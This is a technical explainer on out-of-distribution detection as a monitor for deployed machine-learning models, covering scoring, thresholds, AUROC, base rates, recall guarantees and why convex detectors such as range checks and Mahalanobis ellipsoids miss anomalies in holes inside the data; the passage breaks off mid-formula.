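# Out-of-distribution detection as a monitor for deployed machine-learning systems, and why simple detectors miss anomalies inside the data

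## What out-of-distribution detection is and what it is for

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs that are unlikely to have come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. A detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is. A monitor running beside the deployed model uses that score to accept, reject or escalate the model's answer. Several popular detectors catch inputs far outside the training data but miss those that fall in an empty region in the middle of it.

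*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". "Markedly" is left undefined, and detectors differ mainly in how they quantify it. OOD detection differs from OOD generalisation, which tries to make a model work on unfamiliar inputs rather than notice them (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026).

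### Why an unfamiliar input can get a confident answer

A trained model returns an answer for any input. Developers often assume that inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) discusses this "closed-world assumption" and lists the ways deployment breaks it. Most are mundane, such as a camera starting to blur, fog that is thicker than planned for, or one piece of software using Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

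The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Harrison.ai's model, which drafts reports from X-ray images. The developers used an image generator to make a realistic-looking X-ray of an apple in a human chest and showed it to the model. The model reported a left breast prosthesis, and kept to that reading with high confidence when a follow-up question challenged it. An apple and a prosthesis look somewhat alike on an X-ray, so the mistake is plausible and therefore harder for a reader to catch.

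Nothing in the software had failed. The file was a valid image, the computation ran to the end, and the output looked like any other finding. The arithmetic of an ordinary classifier shows how this can happen. Its last layer produces one number ℓₖ for each class k it has learned, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one for every possible input. If a three-class model produces the numbers 6, 1 and 0 for a picture of something absent from its training data, the first class still gets a probability of 99%. The formula only compares the known classes with one another, and has no term for "none of these" or for the distance between the picture and the training pictures. Harrison.ai's model writes text instead of choosing from a short list, so it could in principle have written that the object was unfamiliar, but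 it named the nearest thing it had learned.

High confidence matters because many systems act on it. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that confident predictions from deployed vision models are accepted automatically, so confident errors spread unnoticed. In eye clinics, software that expects photographs of the retina sometimes receives a picture of the outside of the eye or a chest X-ray. It may still output disease probabilities for these images, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

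Sometimes unfamiliar inputs are so common that a model is useless without a detector. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that identified freshwater insects to assess the health of streams. It was about 90% accurate on the 54 classes it had learned, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and nets also collect pebbles, leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the team estimated that its best method for telling new classes from known ones was wrong about 20% of the time when the false-alarm and miss rates were equal. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved that problem.

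An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector assesses whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the model's answer is correct. Harrison.ai gave its model Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand with an off-topic question. The model's confidence score fell to 0.76, from above 0.80 on ordinary clinical cases, but its answer was correct. A model can also give a wrong answer on a familiar input, and an OOD detector isn't designed to flag that error.

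### Support, density and hull

If each input consists of two measurements, it is a point in the plane, and the training data are a cloud of points. The training distribution is the random process that produced the cloud. Its density p(x) is the probability per unit of area near the point x, so it is high where training points are close together. The distribution's support is the region where training data can occur, and the density is zero outside it.

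A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. In symbols, if a and b belong to the set, so does λa + (1 − λ)b for every λ between 0 and 1. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex set that contains all the points. Equivalently, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

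An interior anomaly lies inside the convex hull of the training data but outside their support. Such anomalies can exist only if the support is not convex, for example because it has a hole, a gap or a bend.

Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet (2017) give a simple example in *Hybrid Isolation Forest*. They spread 1,000 training points evenly over a ring between two circles of radius 1.5 and 4, both centred on (0, 0). The ring is not convex, because (−2, 0) and (2, 0) lie in it but their midpoint, (0, 0), lies in the hole. The convex hull of the ring is the full disc of radius 4, and the hole takes up about 14% of its area. The hull of the 1,000 points is a polygon slightly smaller than the disc, but the hole is still well inside it.

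The centre is hard for a detector to flag for two reasons. It is the average of the distribution, so it is the most typical point if typicality means closeness to the average. Each of its coordinates is also ordinary on its own. About 23 of the 1,000 training points have a horizontal coordinate within 0.1 of zero, and about as many have a vertical coordinate that close to zero. Only the combination is unusual, since no training point has both. The nearest training point is at least 1.5 away, while neighbouring points within the ring are typically about 0.1 apart.

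Whether a point counts as "interior" also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Marteau and colleagues note that the problem disappears if one describes each point by its distance from the centre and its angle. The ring then becomes a rectangle covering distances from 1.5 to 4, and the centre, at distance 0, lies outside it. This works because the ring is a known shape. They add that for most real data, such a change of coordinates does not exist or is hard to find.

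### Three places where an anomaly can lie

An input can lie beyond the edge of the data, like the point (6, 0) in the ring example. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, call this a marginal anomaly and suggest it may be the most common kind in practice. An example is a reading of 90 degrees from a temperature sensor that has never read above 40.

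An input can also lie in a gap within the data, such as the centre of the ring or the space between two separate clusters. Zheng and colleagues call a point in such a gap a central anomaly. For example, a pump that runs at either 1,000 or 3,000 revolutions per minute might one day settle at 2,000. That reading is well within the range of past values, but nobody has seen it before.

An anomaly can also be an unusual concentration of inputs inside a dense region. Suppose 30 of the next 1,000 inputs to the ring detector land within 0.1 of the point (2.5, 0), where we would expect fewer than one if inputs were spread evenly. Something is producing this cluster, perhaps a stuck sensor or a script that repeatedly submits the same payment, but each input on its own is a normal point in the middle of the ring.

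*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a result that explains why the concentration is a different sort of problem. If both the density of normal inputs, p_id(x), and the density of anomalies, p_ood(x), were known, the best possible score would be the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x). No other score catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms. In a hole or beyond the edge, p_id is zero, so the ratio is as large as it can be wherever anomalies occur. In a concentration, p_id is positive, and the ratio is large only because p_ood is larger. A detector that has only normal data can estimate p_id but has to guess p_ood, and the usual guess, often unstated, is that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. Under that guess the ratio depends on p_id alone, and no score that looks at one input at a time can detect the concentration.

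These distinctions are less clear in real data. One of the synthetic tests in *RIFT* (2026), a paper on tree-based anomaly detection, has a sparse cloud and a dense cloud of normal points, with the anomalies in a ring around the dense one. In that test, the distance at which a point counts as outside depends on which cloud it is near.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An anomaly score is a number that is higher for more unusual inputs, and the monitor flags any input that scores above a chosen threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and recall is the share of anomalies that it flags. Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and four anomalies the scores 0.25, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90.

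| Threshold | Normal inputs flagged | False alarm rate | Anomalies flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.22 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Lowering the threshold increases recall but also causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an anomaly and a normal input. The anomaly at 0.25 scores higher than two normal inputs, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. That makes 16 of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below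 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate anomalies as *more* normal than the normal data.

An average AUROC of 0.80 can hide worse-than-chance performance on one type of input. Suppose the anomaly at 0.25 lies in a hole in the data and the other three lie beyond the data's edge. The AUROC is then 14/15, or 0.93, for the three edge anomalies and 2/5, or 0.40, for the one in the hole.

Published error rates can be hard to compare because papers differ on which class they call "positive". *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, treats normal inputs as positives. Its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of anomalies the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. Dietterich instead measures the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. A figure of 30%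 means 70% recall at a 5% false alarm rate under the first convention, and a 30% false alarm rate at 95% recall under the second. Dietterich considers the second more relevant to safety because it starts from the anomalies that a detector must not miss.

### Clean and contaminated training

Detectors also differ in whether their training data contain anomalies. In clean training, the developer fits the detector on normal data only. In contaminated training, the data include some unlabelled anomalies, and the task is often to find those same anomalies. Salehi and colleagues associate clean training with the term "novelty detection" and contaminated training with "anomaly detection", but note that people use the terms interchangeably.

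The difference matters because a contaminating point helps shape the detector that later scores it. Adding a stray point at (10, 0) to the ring data stretches the convex hull to include that point and a long wedge of empty space, while adding one at (0, 0) leaves the hull unchanged.

A deployed monitor is usually closer to the clean case, where the training data contain no anomalies, because its developers fit it before the anomaly that matters has appeared. Marteau and colleagues trained on normal points only. Zheng and colleagues proved their theorems for anomalies already in the data, so those theorems do not automatically apply to new inputs. However, Hodge and colleagues warn that a training set developers assume to be normal may contain unnoticed anomalies.

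Some studies train on labelled anomalies instead, which makes the problem much easier. The retina study reports an AUROC of 1.000 on more than 60,000 images, even for a simple tree-based classifier. But its training set included chest X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs and endoscopy images labelled as foreign, and the foreign images in its external test were also skin photographs and endoscopy images. The result is good evidence that a classifier can filter out the kinds of foreign image it was trained on, but little evidence that it can filter out other kinds.

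With clean data, a developer can fix the false alarm rate in advance, for instance by setting the threshold so that it flags 5% of a held-out set of normal inputs. The developer can't do the same for recall, because it depends on where the anomalies lie, and nobody has them before deployment.

### What "density-agnostic" means

Some detectors do not use the number of training points near an input. They can be described as "density-agnostic", though this is not a standard class in the literature. The clearest example is a test of whether the input falls inside the convex hull of the training data. Moving half the points in the ring to its left side would not change the test's result for any input, as long as the outermost points stayed where they were.

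The label fits an isolation forest only approximately. An isolation forest scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest of the data, without counting neighbours. But Zheng and colleagues showed that, for data on a line, the expected number of splits is a function of the gaps between training points, so the score carries some information about how closely the points are packed. Dietterich describes the method as approximating the distance between an input and the training data.

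## How a monitor works in a deployed system

Developers make most decisions about a monitor before deployment, when they have plenty of normal data and few or no anomalies. They choose what the monitor scores, fit it, set its threshold and decide what happens when it flags an input.

### From training data to a flagged input

A monitor can score a neural network's raw input, its features (the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers) or its output. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's approach. One monitor uses only the image, and measures its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. Another uses the values in the network's last layer before the output. A simpler option is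 to reject any output with a low confidence score.

A monitor that scores only the input isn't affected by the network's mistakes. One that scores the network's features or outputs can use what the network has learned about the task, but its flags are harder to interpret because, as Dario and colleagues point out, the image may be unusual or the network may have misread an ordinary one. The same choice arises with language models, which a later section covers.

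Developers usually prefer a monitor they can add to a trained model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists the usual goals of a detector that is easy to apply, requires no retraining, and does not make the model worse on normal inputs. Other methods change the training, for instance by including examples of outliers, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes.

The next step is to fit the detector to training data. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each of the four image properties and marked its extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor flags an image if any of its four values falls in those extremes.

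If a detector gives each input a single score, an operator aiming for 5% false alarms can score 1,000 normal inputs and set the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores. These inputs should not be the ones used to fit the detector. For example, a detector whose score is the distance to the nearest training point would give every training point a score of zero, since each point is its own nearest neighbour. Isolation forests have a milder form of this problem. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, avoided it by scoring each normal point only with trees built without it.

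The size of the held-out set limits how precisely a developer can set the false alarm rate. With a 5% target, the typical error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 held-out inputs and 0.2 points with 10,000. The held-out inputs must also resemble those the monitor will see in use. A runway monitor that flagged the lowest and highest 1% of training values for each of four properties would flag at most 8% of the training images, but it flagged 19% of the test images, which showed 79 other runways. Some of the test images came from camera positions that the team had excluded from training, which may explain part of the increase.

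When a live input scores above the threshold, the system may withhold the answer, switch to a simpler fallback or hand the case to a person. It may also let the answer through and log the input for retraining. Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing an update strategy before deployment. It should set out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. The right response depends on the setting, since a scientist can examine a flagged insect the next day but a pilot about to land can't wait.

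The choice of threshold can also change which detector is best. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, which compared detectors for unfamiliar internet traffic. Raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30% improved detection by up to 60%, while false detections rose by less than 10%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so the detector with the highest AUROC may not be the best at the threshold in use.

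### Single inputs and drift

A monitor that judges single inputs poorly may still detect a lasting change in the inputs. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for AI models on small local devices. In one test, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles received photographs of house numbers. The monitor flagged only 13.6% of them, with a false alarm rate of 1.03%.

Over many inputs, however, the difference between 1% and 14% is easy to see. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when it has flagged at least 6 of the last 100 inputs. If the flags are independent, this will happen in about 0.06% of normal windows and in 99.5% of windows that contain only house numbers. Consecutive camera frames are rarely independent, so false alarms would be more common. The window also can't reveal a single strange input, because one flag in 100 is what we'd expect from normal data.

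Counting inputs over a batch can also reveal an unusual concentration inside a dense region, such as the cluster of 30 inputs in the ring example. A monitor that scores inputs one at a time would miss this concentration.

Drift in the inputs doesn't always make a model's answers worse. In what Hodge and colleagues call covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. For example, a camera system trained by day might run at night, and its accuracy may or may not fall. In concept drift, the relationship itself changes. A pump with a new part might fail at a pressure that used to be safe, even though its readings look the same as before. A monitor that uses only the inputs can't detect that change, and the true outcomes needed to detect it often arrive late or never. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini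 and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, vendor websites and other sources, and found only two that monitored concept drift.

### OOD detection among other runtime monitors

Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as part of a system's safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. That argument applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed for, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left them.

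Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. An out-of-distribution detector fitted to the training data could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but a sign that is common in the data would look normal even if the model had never learned it.

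Dario and colleagues assign these problems to separate monitors and run them in series. The first checks the operating conditions. In their landing system, it uses the aircraft's position and attitude to reject images taken, for example, more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or at a roll of more than 10 degrees. The second is the input monitor described above. The third, the model monitor, runs after the network and checks for signs that the network has made a mistake. It stores boxes around the last-layer values from correct detections in training, and flags new values that fall outside them. Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for the input monitor, but much of the literature also uses it for detectors that rely on a network's features.

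The training set had 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test set had 2,212 images of other runways. A detection counted as correct only if its box closely matched the true one. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives results as percentages of all the images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
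| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Operating conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Operating conditions and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Input and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but also rejected correct answers on 31% of the images. The paper concludes that this leaves the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

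The results look weaker when compared with rejecting images at random. The input monitor rejected 20% of the images the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right, so it was barely better than chance. The model monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the images the network got wrong and 8% of those it got right. Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones.

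The input monitor was much more useful on damaged images. The team added blur, fog, noise and other effects at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor caught only about one error in 17. One likely reason is that the model monitor relies on values from the network, which the noise has disrupted.

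Under the weakest noise, however, the network was still right on 68% of the images, and the input monitor rejected nearly all of those as well. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage should be rare. The monitor also missed most errors under medium "frosted blur", catching fewer than one in six.

There is little evidence on how monitors perform in everyday use. Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Most of the 45 were non-academic sources, many of them vendors' websites. The review covers every kind of production monitoring, including response times and data quality, so only some of these sources concern OOD detection.

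Naveed and colleagues also found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setting up and investigating. The most common difficulty, reported by 31 sources, was tracing a problem to its cause. Another 15 reported poorly set thresholds, which can produce so many alerts that engineers stop taking them seriously.

### Base rates and blind regions

Even a good detector with a sensible threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 950 of the OOD inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. Only 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are real. At one minute each, checking them all would take a person about 850 hours.

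If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall. The problem is much smaller when anomalies are common. If 20% of the insects in a net belonged to unfamiliar species, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

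Now suppose that half of the 1,000 anomalies fall in a region where the detector is no better than chance, such as a hole in the data. The detector flags those 500 at the same 5% rate as normal inputs, so it catches only 25 of them. It still catches 475 of the other 500, so its overall recall drops from 95% to 50%.

The false alarm rate is still 5%, because it depends only on normal inputs. The number of alarms falls by less than 1%, from 50,900 to 50,450. An operator who doesn't know how many anomalies to expect would have no reason to suspect a problem. Calibrating on more normal data would not help, because none of it comes from the hole. Only anomalies that lie inside the blind region can reveal it.

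### A guarantee on recall

A developer can estimate recall without labelled anomalies if some unlabelled data contain them. Liu, Dietterich and colleagues developed a method for problems like the insect survey. They call inputs from new classes "aliens". Their method needs a clean dataset with no aliens, an unlabelled mixed dataset, and the share α of aliens in the mixed dataset or an upper limit on it. It also assumes that future aliens will come from the same distribution as those in the mixed dataset.

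Let F₀(t), Fₘ(t) and Fₐ(t) be the shares of normal, mixed and alien inputs that score t or less. The mixed data are part normal and part alien, so:

Fₘ(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αFₐ(t)

Rearranging gives the share of aliens that a threshold of t would miss:

Fₐ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α

Suppose 10% of the mixed inputs are aliens, and 97% of the clean inputs and 87.8% of the mixed ones score t or less. Then Fₐ(t), the share of aliens that score t or less, is (0.878 − 0.9 × 0.97) / 0.1 = 0.05, so a threshold of t misses 5% of aliens. The algorithm chooses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q.

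Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. In this example, an error of half a percentage point in Fₘ becomes an error of five points in Fₐ. The guarantee allows for this with an error margin ε and a probability of failure δ, which is why it is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Recall is at least 1 − q − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number n of inputs in each dataset satisfies:

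n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

With q, ε and δ all set to 5%, the method guarantees 90% recall with 95% confidence. It needs about 315,000 inputs in each dataset if 10% of the mixed data are aliens, 35 million if 1% are, and 3.5 billion if 0.1% are, as in the base-rate example. Liu and colleagues found that the formula overestimates the data needed. But in their simulations, which used isolation forests and up to 10,000 inputs per dataset, recall often fell short of the 95% target when the datasets were small and contained few aliens.

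If α is known, the guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. Suppose again that half of the aliens lie in a hole where the detector does no better than chance at any threshold. To reach 95% recall overall, it must catch at least 90% of the aliens in the hole, and it will then flag about 90% of normal inputs too. The blind region would go unnoticed in calibration on normal data, but with this method it shows up as an unusable false alarm rate. In Liu and colleagues' tests on six standard datasets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

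When developers know only an upper limit on α, the guarantee also requires the detector to flag aliens at least as often as normal inputs at every threshold. Liu and colleagues expect most reasonable detectors to meet this condition, but a detector could fail it if most aliens lie in a hole and the detector gives points there lower scores than normal points. The limit also needs to be close to the true value, because overstating α by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points.

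The guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of alien that appears later, or an attacker who designs inputs to get past the monitor. It is also an average, so the aliens the detector misses could all be of one kind.

### Detecting errors instead of unusual inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, and that unusual inputs are only a rough proxy for them. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one, they define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

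D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor would accept every input that the model gets right and reject all others. A perfect OOD detector would also accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, and it would reject unfamiliar ones that the model gets right.

They add that the scope is clearly defined, while "OOD" is not. In one example, brightening images lowered a model's accuracy by about 13%, but more than 80% of its answers were still correct, so it isn't obvious whether those images should count as OOD.

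To test how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where every image came from. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of OOD images and tested two neural networks on each pair, for 54 scenarios in total. Some OOD sets contained new classes, others blurred or otherwise altered images, and others images with small changes designed to fool the network. New classes should suit an OOD detector best, because the model is wrong on every image from a new class. Even with new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed more in the other scenarios, and also rejected many correct answers.

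The problem could be far worse in deployment, where OOD inputs are often rarer than in these tests. In the base-rate example, suppose the model is wrong on all 1,000 OOD inputs and on 2% of the normal ones. It then makes 20,980 errors, and even a perfect OOD detector would catch fewer than 5% of them.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that success at OOD detection was a poor predictor of success at catching errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training data, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at OOD detection. Fitting it only to training images that the network classified correctly raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%. Misclassified training images are often outliers that stretch the boxes.

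The landing experiment, which shares three authors with this paper, gives the objection some support. On ordinary images, the input monitor rejected right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. But on very noisy images, where the network performed worst, the input monitor caught every error, while a system that relied only on the model monitor would have missed most of them.

Developers who focus on errors still need to consider unusual inputs. They can only measure how well a monitor catches errors on the inputs they have, which may not include the unfamiliar ones it will receive later. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* calls for evaluating error detection and OOD detection together, at the level of the whole system.

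In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the opposite criticism, that many so-called OOD detectors don't measure whether an input is OOD. Some measure the model's uncertainty, but a model can be uncertain about a blurred image of a familiar object and confident about a strange object, like the apple in the chest X-ray. Others measure distance in the network's feature space, which also isn't a measure of whether an input is OOD. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on example outliers do not fix this mismatch.

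Which kind of monitor is better depends on how people will use it. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer mainly needs to know if it is wrong. Someone checking whether a system is still operating within its safety case, or choosing data for the next version, needs to know about unfamiliar inputs even when the model gets them right.

### Weighting the variables that matter

Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, propose a detector that ignores unusual values in variables that don't affect the prediction. They designed it for data in tables, such as medical records. If a hospital's patient ID numbers get longer, every new record is unusual, but a model that predicts survival from age and tumour size should work as before.

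Their method, outPro, starts with a random forest, a set of decision trees trained to predict the outcome. It estimates how much each variable matters and gives the important ones weights. For a new input, it finds the rules in the trees that apply, such as "the first variable is above 3 and the fifth is below 1". It then drops the limits on one important variable at a time and counts which training points fit the loosened rules. Training points that fit often, and about equally often for each variable, count as the most similar. The score is the average distance from the input to the most similar points, perhaps 50 of them. One version of the distance between an input x and a training point z is:

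D(x, z) = Σₛ wₛ |xₛ − zₛ|

The sum covers only the important variables, and wₛ is the weight of variable s. If two variables have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of two standard deviations in the first adds 1.8 to the distance, while the same difference in the second adds 0.2. The detector flags inputs that score above the 95th percentile of the training data.

Lu and Ishwaran first tested outPro on simulated data with ten variables, five of which affected the outcome. They created anomalies by shifting the most predictive variable. One version of outPro ranked first at every size of shift, and its lead was clearest when the shifts were small. They then used 61 real and simulated datasets and generated anomalies in three ways. Versions of outPro ranked first when the anomalies had unusual combinations of values or values beyond the observed range. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which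 measures distance from the mean in units of the data's spread, ranked first when the anomalies had distorted values within the observed range. Lu and Ishwaran expected this because they had used a Mahalanobis distance to decide which of those points counted as anomalies.

These tests favour outPro because the researchers altered only the variables that best predicted the outcome, which outPro is designed to prioritise. The first simulation also doesn't test detection of anomalies in holes within the data. Its normal data fill a cube, which is convex, so every anomaly lies outside the cube.

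The weights also depend on what varied in the training data. If a pump's coolant stayed at the same temperature throughout the training data, the forest could not learn that temperature matters. OutPro would then miss a sudden rise in temperature, although a simple check of each variable's range would catch it.

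## Detectors that draw a convex boundary

Many simple detectors accept every input inside one convex region and flag everything outside it. The region may be a box, an ellipsoid or the convex hull of the training data. If such a detector accepts all of its training data, it also accepts every anomaly inside their convex hull.

### Why a convex region accepts the hole

Suppose a convex region C contains the training points x₁ to xₙ. Any point x in their hull is a weighted average α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with non-negative weights that sum to one. With two training points, x lies on the segment between them, so it is in C by the definition of convexity. Now suppose the claim holds for any n − 1 points. If αₙ is 1, then x is a training point. Otherwise,

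x = (1 − αₙ)y + αₙxₙ

where y is the average of the first n − 1 points with weights αᵢ / (1 − αₙ). Those weights also sum to one, so y is in C. Since x lies on the segment between y and xₙ, it is in C too. The region therefore contains the whole hull, including every interior anomaly.

The proof holds for any number of features, any amount of data and any method of fitting the region. Adding training data can't help, because new points either expand the convex hull or leave it unchanged.

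A threshold usually rejects a few training points, so the accepted region only has to contain the convex hull of the rest. *How to Find a Point in the Convex Hull Privately* (2020) defines a point's Tukey depth as the smallest number of training points one must remove to leave it outside the hull of those that remain. A convex detector that rejects fewer training points than this must accept the point. With n training points and d features, some point always has a depth of at least n/(d + 1), though it need not lie in a hole in the data.

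On the ring of Marteau and colleagues, a convex detector that flags the centre must also flag at least 50% of normal inputs. If a convex region leaves out a point, some straight line through that point has the whole region on one side, so the detector flags all the normal data on the other side. Any line through the centre has half of the ring on each side. A line that just touches the edge of the hole cuts off 31% of the ring, so no convex detector with a false alarm rate below 31% can flag anything in the hole.

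Excluding a gap beside a small cluster causes fewer false alarms. Suppose the pump from the first section runs at 1,000 revolutions per minute 97% of the time and at 3,000 the other 3%. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate could shrink its region to the readings near 1,000. It would then flag 2,000, but it would also flag every normal reading at 3,000. Rejecting a few points is more useful when the training data contain strays. For example, dropping the stray at (10, 0) removes the wedge of empty space it added to the ring's hull.

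### Range checks and ellipsoids

The simplest convex detector is a range check. It accepts an input x if every feature xⱼ lies between a lower and an upper limit:

lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) specifies a check of this kind for a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters. The software outputs "validity = True" if every parameter is within its limits and "False" otherwise. The limits can be narrower than the range the sensors supply, because the training data may cover some values poorly or the model may perform badly on them. But narrowing a range only trims its ends, so it can't exclude a gap in the middle. The runway monitor in the previous section, which flags extreme values of four image properties, has the same problem.

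A range check also accepts odd combinations of ordinary values. For the ring, the limits are −4 and 4 on each axis, so the check accepts (3.5, 3.5), which is outside even the convex hull. In *Anomaly detection using data depth*, Mozharovskyi and Valla (2024) simulate a production line with two correlated measurements of each item. Limits on each measurement caught three of four anomalies. They missed the fourth because only the combination of its measurements was unusual.

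An ellipse around the same 500 training points caught all four. It comes from the Mahalanobis distance, whose formula for data with mean μ is:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, moving a given distance from the mean increases D more in directions where the data vary less. The inputs with D below a threshold fill an ellipsoid, which is convex.

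The ring shows what this means for interior anomalies. For points spread evenly between radii 1.5 and 4, the average squared distance from the centre is (1.5² + 4²)/2 = 9.125. The two coordinates contribute equally, so each has a variance of 4.56 and a standard deviation of 2.14. Their covariance is zero because the ring is symmetric. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the ordinary distance from the centre divided by 2.14:

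| Place | Distance from centre | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty centre | 0 | 0 |
| Inner edge of the ring | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 3.91 | 1.83 |
| Outer edge of the ring | 4 | 1.87 |

The detector gives its lowest anomaly score to the centre. Every point in the hole scores lower than every point in the ring, so the AUROC for anomalies in the hole is 0, and changing the threshold can't fix this.

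Anomalies in the training data cause a separate problem. When Mozharovskyi and Valla refitted the ellipse to only 25 items, including the four anomalies, it stretched to enclose all four. A common remedy estimates the mean and covariance from the most compact subset that contains at least half of the points. This reduces the influence of outliers, but the boundary is still an ellipsoid. A later section covers the Mahalanobis distance applied to a neural network's features.

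Combining convex rules doesn't help either. Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure use such rules to define an "applicability domain", the set of compounds for which they trust a model. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of persistent industrial chemicals, combines a range check with a limit on leverage. The leverage of a compound x is

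h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

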